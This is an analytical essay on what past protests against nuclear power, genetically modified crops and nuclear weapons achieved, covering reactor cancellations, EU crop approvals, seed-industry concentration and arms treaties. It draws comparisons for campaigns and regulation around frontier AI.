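The 1970s brought slower growth in electricity demand as well as protests. Electricity use in the United States had been growing by about 7 percent a year, enough to double in a decade. After 1973 it grew less than half as fast, and utilities found that they had ordered far more power stations than they needed. They cancelled almost every reactor ordered after that year.

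Slower demand can't be the whole explanation, because demand also slowed in France, which kept building until it had a surplus of electricity. France's state-owned utility could borrow with government backing, while most American utilities were private companies that had to persuade investors and state regulators. Delay also made slow demand more damaging, because a utility still waiting for a permit when the demand forecasts proved wrong could cancel, whereas a plant finished on schedule was already running. Kolb argues that protest and litigation led to many cancellations by causing such delays, even though judges rarely ordered a cancellation.

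Interest rates work in a similar way. A utility that has borrowed to build a plant pays interest until it can sell electricity:

debt at opening = money already borrowed × (1 + interest rate)^(years of delay)

Suppose a utility has already borrowed $1 billion when its plant is delayed by 86 months, the American average. At 5 percent interest, it will owe about $1.4 billion by the time the plant opens. At 12 percent, a common rate in the early 1980s, it will owe about $2.3 billion. With the French delay of 16 months, even 12 percent interest would raise the debt only to about $1.2 billion. The calculation overstates the effect because real utilities spend part of the money during the delay, but it still shows that high interest rates added most to debt where opponents could cause long delays.

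American reactor orders collapsed before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so accidents explain less of the fall than people often assume. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power: The Decision Makers Speak*, point out that utilities ordered no reactors in the years after the accident, and say that activists, concerned citizens and the media had taken decisions away from professionals. But orders had already fallen from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978. Three Mile Island made a recovery less likely and led to cancellations of plants already on order.

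Kolb's 40 percent for the United States is an upper limit on what protest achieved there, because it includes reactors that utilities would have cancelled anyway. Kolb attributes a small cut in the French program to excess capacity rather than protest. Treating American cancellations the same way would lower the American figure, perhaps by a lot.

### How much opposition added to costs

According to a 1981 article in the German nuclear industry's own magazine, reported by Kolb, electricity from new German reactors cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without delays from court orders and changes in safety requirements. By that estimate, delays accounted for almost 60 percent of the cost. The industry had an obvious interest in a high number, and the estimate doesn't separate the effect of court orders from that of changes in safety requirements.

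That separation is the main point of dispute. Charles Komanoff, an American energy analyst, calculated in 1981 that stricter standards during the 1970s had doubled the materials, equipment and labor needed for each unit of nuclear capacity and tripled the design work. Kolb attributes part of this increase to protest and litigation. But regulators also learned from experience. In 1975 a worker's candle started a fire that disabled safety systems at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and new fire rules would have followed even without protests.

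The sociologist Elizabeth Nichols argued in 1987 that American utilities gave up on reactors mainly for economic reasons. Kolb replies that politics had partly created those economic conditions. Both can be right, and nobody has measured how much of the cost increase was due to politics.

France is a rough comparison case because its protesters caused little delay and its rules were stable. Arnulf Grubler's *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (2010) found that construction costs still rose substantially there, even after adjusting for inflation. Some of the increase elsewhere would probably have happened without opposition, as reactors became larger and more complicated. The German magazine's 60 percent is almost certainly too high an estimate of what protesters alone added.

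### Where the reactor industry went

Chinese and Russian companies now dominate reactor construction. In January 2025 the International Energy Agency reported that work had started on 52 reactors worldwide since 2017, 25 of them Chinese designs and 23 Russian. China builds mostly at home, while Russia is the leading exporter, with projects in Turkey, Egypt, Bangladesh and India. South Korea has built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates and signed a contract in 2025 for two in the Czech Republic. The United States completed two in the state of Georgia in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and France connected a new reactor to its grid in 2024, twelve years late.

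The link from protest to lost capability is fairly direct in the case of Siemens, which had built all of the German reactors that closed last. In September 2011 it announced that it was leaving the nuclear business and dropped a planned partnership with Russia's Rosatom. Its chief executive, Peter Löscher, said the company was responding to the position German society and politicians had taken on nuclear power.

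Nuclear industries in other countries declined without much protest. Britain had one of the weakest movements in Kolb's sample and abandoned none of its planned reactors, yet it no longer builds reactors of its own design and is buying French ones. France also went years without starting a new reactor, because it already had enough. The declining industries all had a long gap in orders, during which experienced engineers and suppliers retired or moved on. Protest helped cause that gap in Germany and the United States, along with slow demand and high costs.

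China developed a reactor industry mainly because its government wanted one and had the electricity demand to support it. Western suppliers with few orders at home also had a strong reason to sell to China, which insisted on receiving the technology as well as the power stations, so protests in the West may have sped up the shift a little. They probably didn't much change the number of countries able to build reactors, since China and South Korea gained that ability as Germany and Sweden lost it.

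Protest succeeded completely in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which kept nuclear power out. These countries had the least effect on this outcome because none of them was likely to become a supplier.

A country can abandon nuclear power stations and still keep other nuclear technology. Germany still hosts a uranium enrichment plant belonging to Urenco, which is partly owned by the utilities Eon and RWE, though they no longer need its fuel. The German government now wants to buy into Urenco, apparently in part for military purposes, according to taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026).

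### Policies that diverged

For most of the past fifty years, protest made national nuclear policies diverge. Austria and Denmark never operated nuclear power plants, Italy closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum, Germany phased out nuclear power gradually, and France came to rely on it for most of its electricity. EU countries have since argued over whether nuclear power deserves the same treatment as renewable energy.

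Policies are now converging again, in the direction the protesters opposed. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) reports that pro-nuclear parties are set to lead in Spain, which leaves Germany as the main open question. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that a group of former managers of German plants and other experts has told the government that restarting reactors is technically feasible. The group has an interest in the answer, but Germany's debate over a restart shows that even a completed phase-out may not be permanent.

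International rules on nuclear safety came mostly in response to accidents. Five months after Chernobyl, governments agreed on a convention requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. In 1994 they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and contains no penalties. Protesters influenced safety standards mainly within their own countries. CFR's respondents similarly expected a serious AI accident to do more for common rules than protests would.

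### Reactors and data centers

Like a nuclear power station, a frontier AI data center is a large, visible site that needs local permits. Its developer also spends heavily before earning anything, so opponents can harm the developer by delaying the project, even if they never stop it.

Delay should hurt AI developers even more than it hurt reactor builders. A reactor that opens 56 months late, the West German average, still produces as much electricity as planned. If frontier training compute kept growing at its current rate, it would increase about 1,800-fold in that time, so a developer that depended on the delayed site would fall far behind, even if it later installed newer chips there. But developers can build the largest data centers in under two years, which leaves opponents much less time to organise. West Germany's movement took about two years to get from Wyhl to the court rulings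 of 1977.

AI developers can also move more easily than nuclear utilities could. A German utility had to supply customers through the European grid, so it could not replace a blocked reactor with one in Texas. An AI company can train a model in Texas or Abu Dhabi and immediately sell it in Germany.

Slowing demand for electricity also helped the protesters of the 1970s, because it turned many of their delays into cancellations. In 2026 AI companies want all the computing power they can get, so they have good reason to wait out a lawsuit or pay for another site. If investment in AI fell sharply, companies would look for projects to drop and would probably start with those already late, so delays caused by local opposition could lead to cancellations, as they did for American reactors.

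## Protests against genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are crops whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory. Unlike opponents of nuclear power, who had to keep power stations from opening, opponents of GM crops could also persuade shops to refuse the product. They did this across most of Europe within about three years in the late 1990s, without a disaster like Chernobyl to help them, and the EU stopped approving new GM crops. The case also bears on market concentration, because a handful of companies now sell most GM seed, which critics of strict regulation blame on the cost of getting a crop approved.

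### How Europe stopped approving new crops

Few Europeans had thought much about GM crops before 1996. In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"), after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. American GM soybeans reached European ports later that year, mixed with ordinary ones. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had produced a cloned sheep, Dolly.

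Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023), a study of the protests based on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians, argues that BSE and the cloning of Dolly the sheep triggered a change in the public mood, although neither had anything to do with GM crops. Newspapers wrote more about GM food and became more hostile to it. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

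Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets to shoppers and pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. The British frozen-food chain Iceland dropped them in March 1998, and other large European supermarkets and food manufacturers had followed by spring 1999. Other activists blocked ships or destroyed crops in the fields, often secretly, because they aimed to make field trials more expensive. Security for one British trial of GM wheat cost an extra £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops they didn't expect to be able to sell.

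Protests against GM crops were mostly small. Harrison found no demonstration in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. The campaign's strength came from shoppers, who could support it without attending events.

Similar campaigns in the United States achieved much less. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) argues that the British movement effectively closed the country's market for GM food while the American one had a negligible impact, partly because the food industry was organised differently in the two countries. A few supermarket chains sold most of Britain's groceries, many under their own brands, so campaigners had to persuade only a few companies. Each chain worried about losing customers to the others and saved very little money by using GM ingredients. *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (Schurman, 2004) calls industry structure a primary reason for the movement's success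 in Western Europe. Industry structure plays the same role in this explanation as the political opportunity structure does in Kitschelt's account of nuclear power.

The seed companies also helped their opponents. In *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies* (2010), Schurman and Munro describe how managers came to share their scientists' excitement and marketed GM crops aggressively and with much hype, which outraged activists and gave them an easy target. Their book *Fighting for the Future of Food* concludes, according to Messer's review, that events might have gone differently if the companies had listened more.

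Governments began to act before most supermarkets did. In early 1997 Austria and Luxembourg banned an insect-resistant maize that the EU had just approved. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. EU governments voted on each crop, with more votes for larger countries, and 26 of the 87 votes were enough to block an approval. The five countries had 30 votes, but would have had only 10 without France and Italy, whose environment ministers both came from Green parties.

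The European Commission, the EU's executive, could legally have approved GM crops when member governments were deadlocked, but chose not to. Harrison dates the halt in approvals from 1999 to 2002, though the EU did not approve another GM crop until May 2004.

Harrison's estimate that protests added 30 to 50 percentage points to the chance of this halt seems reasonable. BSE would have made governments more careful about food even without the protests, but it alone did not give them a reason to single out GM crops. The campaign also had public support and allies in power, which Giugni found most movements need.

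### Common rules in Europe, a split with America

The national bans at first left companies facing different restrictions in different countries, and companies came to prefer a single EU standard. Because the strictest governments could block a lenient standard, the common rules ended up close to what those governments wanted. EU laws passed in 2001 and 2003 required a risk assessment for every GM crop, records tracing it through the supply chain, and a label on food in which more than 0.9 percent of any ingredient was GM. The United States regulated GM crops mostly under existing laws and did not require labels nationally until 2022.

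In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, all exporters of GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the EU's halt on approving GM crops. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that nine bans in six European countries lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe, and it left the EU's approval law in place. The EU later settled with Canada and Argentina but not with the United States, and several national bans survived. The WTO could not bring the two sides under one set of rules, although it can authorise trade sanctions, which makes it stronger than any body that now deals with AI.

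The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an international treaty adopted in 2000, allows countries to refuse imports of living GM organisms as a precaution when the science is uncertain. More than 170 countries have joined, but the United States, Canada and Argentina have not, so the treaty doesn't bind several of the largest exporters.

After 2004, EU governments still disagreed about nearly every new GM crop. A 2015 law let each government ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use or the effect on farmers' incomes, and 19 of the 28 member states used it for all or part of their territory. Farmers in Spain continued to grow GM maize that farmers in France were not allowed to grow.

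In 2018 opponents of GM crops won again, this time in court. The Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union whose members had destroyed GM crops in the 1990s, had brought a case about newer techniques such as gene editing. Gene editing can change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding genes from another species. The EU's highest court held that the GM laws covered plants made with these techniques.

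The EU has now reversed much of that ruling. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises a law adopted on June 17, 2026, which puts gene-edited plants into two categories. Plants with a small number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from the GM rules. More heavily altered plants, and any plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide, will still need a risk assessment and approval, and national governments may still ban their cultivation. Older GM crops, which contain genes from unrelated species, stay under the existing law. According to the European Commission, the new rules apply from July 17, 2028.

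Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Sellers will have to label bags of the lightly edited seed, but the food made from it will not carry a GM label.

The campaigns therefore produced coherence within Europe and fragmentation between Europe and the Americas, although European countries were always more consistent in law than in what they grew. In CFR's terms, the overall result was still fragmentation, because the major countries never shared enforced rules. The 2026 law narrows the gap for gene-edited plants, which several other countries already regulate leniently. As with nuclear power, the convergence came decades later and in the direction the protesters opposed.

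### What approval costs

Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, say that the studies the EU requires often bring the cost of developing a GM crop to several tens of millions of euros. They conclude that this effectively limits the market to large multinational companies. Their review doesn't break down the cost. They support lighter rules for gene editing.

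Other cost estimates vary with what they count. In 2007 the economists Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes, Julian Alston and Kent Bradford put the cost of regulatory compliance for an insect-resistant maize at roughly $7 million to $15 million. In 2011 an industry-commissioned survey of the largest companies by the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the average cost of discovering, developing and authorising a new trait at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation. A 2022 follow-up by AgbioInvestor found a lower total of $115 million but a higher regulatory cost of about $43 million.

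Regulation makes up between a quarter and two-fifths of the fixed cost, by the companies' own figures. In the entry model, where n is the number of firms, removing a quarter of the fixed cost would raise n + 1 by about 16 percent, and removing 38 percent would raise it by about 27 percent. A market that can only just support three firms needs a 25 percent rise, from 4 to 5, to make room for a fourth, so removing the regulatory cost could add one firm or none.

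The averages probably understate the burden on small developers. Large companies spend heavily on research because they test thousands of genes to find one worth selling. A university laboratory that already has a promising plant may have spent very little on it, so approval could be most of its total cost. The laboratory also has to pay for approval before it can sell any seed. Public researchers have won approval at least once, for a virus-resistant papaya developed by scientists at Cornell University and the University of Hawaii. American regulators cleared it in the 1990s, when the requirements were lighter.

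### Why so few seed companies are left

The four largest companies' share of the world seed market rose from 21 percent in 1994 to 33 percent in 2000 and 54 percent in 2009, according to economists at the US Department of Agriculture. Dow and DuPont merged in 2017 and later turned their farm business into Corteva. ChemChina bought Syngenta for $43 billion, and Bayer bought Monsanto for $63 billion in 2018. From 2018 to 2020, Bayer and Corteva supplied the seed for about 72 percent of the land planted with maize in the United States and 66 percent of that planted with soybeans.

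The argument against regulation is that it favors large companies. A company that sells many products in many countries can spread the cost of approval over large sales and keep a permanent staff who know the rules. A small company with one good plant has to sell it or license it to a larger one. Strict European rules can add to the cost of approval even for seed sold in the United States, because American farmers who export are reluctant to plant a crop that Europe won't accept. If this is right, protests would be partly responsible for the advantage of large companies, since they helped make the European rules strict.

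Patents are another possible explanation. From the 1980s the US Patent Office allowed companies to patent plants and genes. Anyone who wanted to build on an invention had to negotiate with its owner, and buying a rival can be easier than negotiating with it. A review in 2000 found about 70 patents, held by more than 30 organisations, that could apply to golden rice, a GM rice with added vitamin A precursors.

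GM traits also depend on what economists call complementary assets, things an inventor needs to make money from an invention but may not own. A gene that protects soybeans from a weedkiller has little value until someone breeds it into high-yielding varieties, which seed companies own. Monsanto, which had the gene and sold the weedkiller, bought the seed companies Asgrow, Holden's and DeKalb between 1996 and 1998. Gregory Graff, Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small found in 2003 that the need to combine such assets helped explain the industry's mergers.

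The timing suggests that patents and complementary assets are the better explanation for the early mergers, because Monsanto made these purchases before the European halt began and before the EU tightened its rules. Vegetable seed companies have also merged, although almost no GM vegetables are on sale. The cost of GM approval therefore can't explain Monsanto's 2005 purchase of Seminis, then the largest vegetable seed company, for $1.4 billion.

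Gene editing gives better evidence for the effect of regulation. In 2015 Argentina began to exempt many gene-edited products from its GM rules. Agustina Whelan, Patricia Gutti and Martin Lema reported in 2020 that local companies and public research institutions had developed most of the exempted products, whereas multinationals dominated GM approvals. One would expect this if approval costs had kept small developers out. But gene editing is also cheaper than the older methods, and an exempted product may never reach the market.

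The EU's new law will provide a cleaner test because it removes most of the approval cost for lightly edited plants but still lets companies patent them, with safeguards such as a voluntary code of conduct on licensing. If many small breeders bring these plants to market after 2028, but few do so with edited plants that still need full approval, regulation was probably a serious barrier. If the exempt plants also come mainly from Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta, patents and complementary assets are the more likely cause. Researchers would have to count the products on sale and check who owns the patents in them, because a small breeder that depends on a licence from Corteva is not fully independent.

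The two explanations can also reinforce each other. A company owns the data it submits for approval, so a finished approval is an asset that a newcomer has to buy, or else repeat the process.

Protests may also have contributed to the mergers by reducing demand. Novartis and AstraZeneca, which mainly sold medicines, spun off and merged their farm businesses to form Syngenta in 2000, when GM crops had become an embarrassment in Europe. Low crop prices had also made farm chemicals less profitable, so the protests were at most part of the reason. Overall, regulation probably made the seed industry somewhat more concentrated, but the industry would have become concentrated anyway.

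### Where the crops and the research went

Farmers outside Europe adopted GM crops quickly. In 2018 American farmers planted more than 70 million hectares, and Brazil, Argentina, Canada and India also grew them widely. Europe's share of the world total was 0.05 percent, according to Harrison.

European protests helped keep some GM crops off American farms, even though the American movement had little direct effect. Monsanto had to abandon its efforts to commercialise GM potatoes and wheat in the United States because food companies, and eventually farmers, feared losing customers at home and overseas. Messer reports that European resistance also influenced opposition to GM crops in developing countries, especially in Africa.

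Some European research moved or stopped. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops solely for the European market, citing a lack of acceptance. Gene-editing research is now under way in more than 35 countries. Regnault-Roger and colleagues say that China accounts for a large share of it, and their review lists five countries that have approved gene-edited plants for sale, none of them in the EU.

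*From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) is the best study of how protests affected research capacity, though it concerns medicines. It followed six German drug companies during protests against genetic engineering in the 1980s, using interviews with 18 people involved, company documents and press coverage. In the early 1980s, German firms and researchers applied for more biotechnology patents per person than Americans did. By the early 1990s, Hoechst had an idle $37 million plant in Frankfurt, Bayer had delayed a plant in Wuppertal, and both companies had shifted production abroad.

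The activists achieved this without a boycott or a ban. Their protests made executives who supported biotechnology less influential inside their companies, and their legal objections made permits unpredictable. Boehringer Mannheim got approval within a few months to expand a plant in Bavaria, while Hoechst waited at least four years for approval in Frankfurt. One executive told Weber and colleagues that launching a drug a year late cut its total return by 30 percent, while exceeding the development budget by half cut it by only 10 percent.

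The big companies suffered most. Bayer, Hoechst and BASF also made chemicals, and managers from those divisions could argue for spending the money on something less controversial. The specialist drug makers Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim had no such competition between divisions and did well. Protests that raise costs equally for everyone have the opposite effect, favouring the largest firms. But six companies are a small sample, and the two specialists were in areas where activists were weaker, so location could explain part of their success.

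If the pattern holds for AI, protests would discourage a company with many other businesses, such as Google, more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have little other business. That would leave fewer companies at the frontier. This is a weak prediction, though, because AI is now much more important to Google than biotechnology was to a chemical company in 1985.

### Shoppers and AI users

The European campaign worked partly because shoppers gave up little by avoiding GM food, which was no tastier or healthier than other food and hardly any cheaper. AI products, however, are useful to many of the people who might boycott them. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that disguises a user's location rose by 400 percent, according to *Go Mobilize*.

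It also gives reasons to doubt that a boycott could stop AI development: people use AI in too many ways to avoid it all, many AI models are free, and developers were not building them for short-term profit. The last reason is less convincing now than it was in 2023, because companies paying for enormous data centers need revenue and losing customers would hurt them more.

People often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. A bank may use it to assess a loan or an employer to sort job applications, and the applicant can rarely choose another system. GM ingredients were also invisible to shoppers until campaigners won labels and supermarkets removed the ingredients on shoppers' behalf. The boycott failed for products that didn't need a label. The EU imports tens of millions of tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year to feed animals, and most of it is GM. EU law doesn't require a GM label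 on the resulting meat, milk and eggs, and most shoppers buy them without knowing that the animals ate GM feed. German consumers in the 1980s likewise accepted genetically engineered medicines from abroad while activists opposed the factories that would have made them in Germany.

Campaigners against AI could look for an equivalent of the supermarkets, such as large employers, banks or public agencies that buy AI on behalf of many people. But a supermarket in 1998 risked losing customers to its rivals if it kept GM ingredients, whereas a company in 2026 is more likely to worry about falling behind its rivals if it gives up AI. Campaigners would probably do better to demand something buyers can easily do, such as refusing suppliers that don't publish safety tests, than to demand that they stop using AI altogether.

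Europe's route to strict common rules would also be hard to repeat. It depended on national governments that could impose their own bans and then veto a weaker EU standard. Harrison points out that the EU's AI Act largely prevents member states from setting stricter rules for frontier models. American states have more freedom, but a company could respond to limits on training in California by training in Texas. Rules on selling AI are harder to escape because they apply wherever the developer is based. Such rules could keep a product out of Europe, as similar rules did with GM food, but American and Chinese companies could still build it.

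## Protests against nuclear weapons

Campaigns against nuclear power and GM crops mostly changed rules within one country or within Europe. Protests against nuclear weapons are a better test of whether protest can produce international rules, because governments rarely limit their weapons unless their rivals do the same. Protesters demanded such limits from the 1950s onward, and nuclear-armed governments eventually accepted several. Historians still disagree about how much the protests contributed to this.

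### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb. In the United States, scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in children's milk teeth. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations (UN) a petition from more than 9,000 scientists who wanted the tests to stop.

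President Eisenhower was open to arms control but had not planned to start with limits on nuclear testing. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, concludes that protest at home and abroad convinced Eisenhower's administration that it would have to make a halt to testing its top priority. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. In August 1963 the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

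The historian Lawrence Wittner credits public pressure with both the 1958 halt and President Kennedy's decision to sign the treaty, according to the Wilson Center. But Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had other reasons to want an agreement. They had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and Kennedy hoped a ban would make it harder for China to build a bomb.

Protesters had little say over the terms. Many of them wanted to end all testing, but instruments at the time could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviet Union would allow no more than three, and the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Knopf found that in later campaigns, too,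 protest could put a subject on the agenda but hardly affected the details once serious negotiations began.

Campaigners can become useful again when a treaty needs ratifying, which in the United States takes two-thirds of the Senate. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and a founder of the anti-testing group SANE, had carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. In 1963 he helped the White House organise a public campaign to ratify the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate approved by 80 votes to 19.

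### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1979 several peace groups were calling for the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if they asked the Soviet Union to stop as well. The following year Forsberg started the largest American campaign against nuclear weapons by publishing a proposal for both countries to freeze the testing, production and deployment of these weapons.

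The idea of a nuclear freeze spread through town meetings and local ballots. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it in March 1982. On June 12, nearly a million people marched in New York in what was then the largest political rally in American history. That fall, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it, and in all but three of the cities and counties that did. These referendums covered about a third of the US electorate. In polls from 1983, an average of 72 percent of Americans supported a freeze and 20 percent opposed it.

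In May 1983 the US House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution for a nuclear freeze by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate rejected the freeze. Democrats included it in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election by a wide margin. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze, and the movement shrank.

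President Reagan's language changed much sooner than his policy. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, he began saying in public that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told protesters against nuclear war, "I'm with you". But by November he was claiming that foreign agents had helped instigate the freeze campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

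Knopf's research suggests that Reagan's officials had wanted to finish modernising American weapons before negotiating with the Soviet Union, and that the Freeze made them start earlier. Talks on long-range weapons opened on June 29, 1982, seventeen days after the New York march. Reagan had announced them in May, so the march didn't cause them, though the campaign leading up to it may have.

Western Europe had its own protests, against American medium-range missiles that NATO planned to station there from 1983. According to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, West European leaders pressed the new Reagan administration in early 1981 to resume talks on these weapons, and its officials disagreed over how to respond. That November, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones it already had. Some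 American officials liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse it, and Moscow did refuse it for years.

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. According to The Nation, he signalled acceptance of the zero option at a summit in Reykjavík in October 1986. Reagan had made the offer partly to calm the public in Europe, and it became hard to withdraw once Gorbachev accepted it. In December 1987, the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them.

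### The dispute over the cause

Wittner relies heavily on testimony from Reagan's officials. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many of his colleagues saw the Freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defense plans. Robert McFarlane, a national security adviser, told Wittner in 1999 that officials had feared for their weapons budget and the 1984 election. These recollections show that the movement worried the administration, but not that it changed policy.

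A passage in George Shultz's memoirs comes closer to showing a change of mind. Shultz, then secretary of state, recalls Reagan saying in fall 1983 that if "things get hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner connects the remark to the protests that fall. Reagan may equally have been thinking of relations with Moscow, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner in September.

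*Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) statistically tested what made the United States willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War and found that protest was a significant factor. This finding concerns the decision to start talks, not whether they succeeded. The effect of protest is also hard to separate from the effect of the events that provoke it. A Wilson Center publication cites Wittner's view that the peace movement rose and fell with perceived nuclear crises, and a crisis can by itself prompt leaders to negotiate.

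The best-known rival explanation is that the American military build-up forced the Soviet Union to make concessions. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes George Bush boasting in 1992 that the administration had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd", and names the historian John Lewis Gaddis among those who hold a similar view. They have a good argument from the sequence of events. NATO began deploying its missiles in November 1983 despite enormous demonstrations, and four years later the Soviet Union accepted roughly what Reagan had offered in 1981. If the protesters had stopped the deployment, Moscow would have had much less reason to give up its own missiles.

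Gorbachev, his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev and the former ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin all denied that American military strength had intimidated them, though they had an obvious interest in doing so. According to notes of a Politburo meeting shortly before Reykjavík, Gorbachev warned his colleagues that without concessions the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race it could not manage. That supports part of the build-up argument, but it also shows that he thought concessions were a sensible way out.

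Other historians give most of the credit to Gorbachev. The American build-up was under way throughout the early 1980s, but the three Soviet leaders before him did not respond to it as he did. Wittner accepts that Gorbachev was essential but argues that the peace movement had influenced him. Gorbachev said in a 1988 interview that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, and he often met Western campaigners. He was trying to win over Western opinion and had reason to flatter the campaigners, so his actions are better evidence than the interview. In 1985 he halted Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States, as campaigners had urged.

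Some campaigners are sceptical about the Freeze too. NuclearBan.US's *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty* argues that American nuclear policy did not change between 1981 and 1984, and attributes the eventual change to boycotts and divestment campaigns that grew later in the decade. The first claim is overstated if Knopf is right about the timing of the talks. The second is hard to reconcile with the treaty's history, because the Soviet Union was the side that changed its position in 1986 and 1987, and it had little reason to care about American companies' sales.

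The protests probably brought the United States into talks earlier and made Reagan keener to be seen seeking peace, while the treaty depended on Gorbachev. Harrison's figures are consistent with this. If protests added 20 to 40 percentage points to the chance of Reagan's change of course, and 5 to 15 points to the chance of the later treaties, then the change of course made those treaties roughly 25 to 38 points more likely (5/20 and 15/40). This calculation ignores any direct influence protesters had on Gorbachev, but the result seems reasonable given that the treaties still needed a willing partner.

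### Sweden and Kazakhstan

The Freeze was about how many weapons two countries had. In Sweden and Kazakhstan, campaigners faced governments that were deciding whether to have any.

Sweden began working toward a nuclear bomb in the 1940s. According to Harrison, it had the technical ability to build one by the late 1950s, when leading members of the governing Social Democratic Party were in favor. Opponents formed the Action Group against Swedish Nuclear Bombs, and the party's own women's federation came out against the bomb. Public opinion turned against it over the following decade, and the government formally gave up the program in 1968.

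There are at least three other explanations. A small arsenal might have drawn Sweden into a war without doing much to deter one. It would also have been expensive, and military commanders who had wanted the bomb began to worry that it would use up the money for aircraft and ships. Sweden could also expect some protection from the United States, which discouraged the program. Opposition inside the governing party probably mattered most in the late 1950s, when it helped persuade the government to put off a decision, which gave the government time to be persuaded by the other arguments. Harrison's range of 1 to 15 points is wide mainly because nobody knows what Sweden would have decided if it had been forced to choose in 1958.

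Protests in Kazakhstan had a more definite result. The Soviet Union had carried out more than 450 nuclear tests near the city of Semipalatinsk. In February 1989, after radioactive gas leaked from an underground test, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov launched a movement named Nevada-Semipalatinsk in solidarity with protesters at the American test site. According to Harrison, the movement forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. The site closed in 1991, and Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, acknowledged that the protests had been key.

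It is much less clear that the movement also disarmed the country. Kazakhstan inherited more than a thousand strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. In 1992 Nazarbayev suggested keeping them for a time, partly because he feared Russia. The United States offered money and technical help to remove them, under a program that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had created on the advice of arms control experts. Moscow still controlled the launch codes, so Kazakhstan could not readily have used the weapons. The last warheads left in 1995.

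Belarus and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads at the same time as Kazakhstan and also gave them up. Belarus did so without a comparable movement against nuclear testing, which suggests that American aid, Russian pressure and the lack of launch codes could have been enough in Kazakhstan too. Kazakhstan's movement made disarmament more popular at home, but Harrison's estimate of 5 to 15 points seems too high.

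### Common rules that keep the bomb in few hands

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the clearest example of a treaty that makes rules more coherent and keeps capability concentrated. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate toward disarmament.

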